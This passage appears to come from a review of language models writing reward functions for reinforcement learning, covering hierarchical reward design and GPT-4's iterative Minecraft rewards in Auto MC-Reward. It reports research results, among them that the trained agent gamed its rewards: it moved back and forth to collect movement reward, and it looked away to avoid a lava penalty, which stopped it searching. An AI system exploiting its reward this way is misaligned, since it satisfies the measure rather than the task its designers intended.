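In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason to separate the levels. They prove that a pair of rewards, one for choosing the next subtask and one for carrying it out, can express preferences that a single reward based on the state and action can't, such as which subtask should follow which. But they assume that the subtasks are already known, so their result doesn't address how an agent first completes a difficult one.

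### Minecraft

Minecraft adds a three-dimensional world that the agent sees as images. *Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write reward functions for the steps toward getting a diamond. GPT-4 decided only whether an event was good or bad, and the program fixed the size of the reward at 1 for final success or failure and 0.1 for everything else. After each round of training, GPT-4 read records of ten failed attempts and suggested changes.

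The revisions for finding diamond ore show why one round wasn't enough. The first function rewarded movement, and the agent moved back and forth on the spot. Because agents kept dying in lava, a later version penalized having lava in view. The agent then learned to look up or down to avoid seeing the lava, so it could no longer search properly. After another revision, the agent turned left or right instead and kept searching.

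Before reinforcement learning, the agent had learned to imitate 153 hours of recorded play by another program. Reinforcement learning added only 256,000 steps, or about three and a half hours of play. The success rate for the whole task rose from 28.8% to 36.5% in forests and from 0% to 28.1% on plains, where trees are rare.

The gain was larger on the plains because the imitating agent was missing a single step there. It could do much of what comes later, but it couldn't get wood, which every tool requires. In a separate test, it walked up to a tree within 2,000 steps in only 2.5% of attempts. With GPT-4's reward for getting closer to trees, that rose to 73.4%. In the search for diamond ore, by contrast, the imitating agent already succeeded in 38.9% of attempts, and the added reward raised this only to 45.2%. Training on the sparse reward alone cut the agent's success rate to 0.5%. Li and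 colleagues found that agents trained this way often got stuck in one place, for example because they kept looking up and couldn't break the rock around them.
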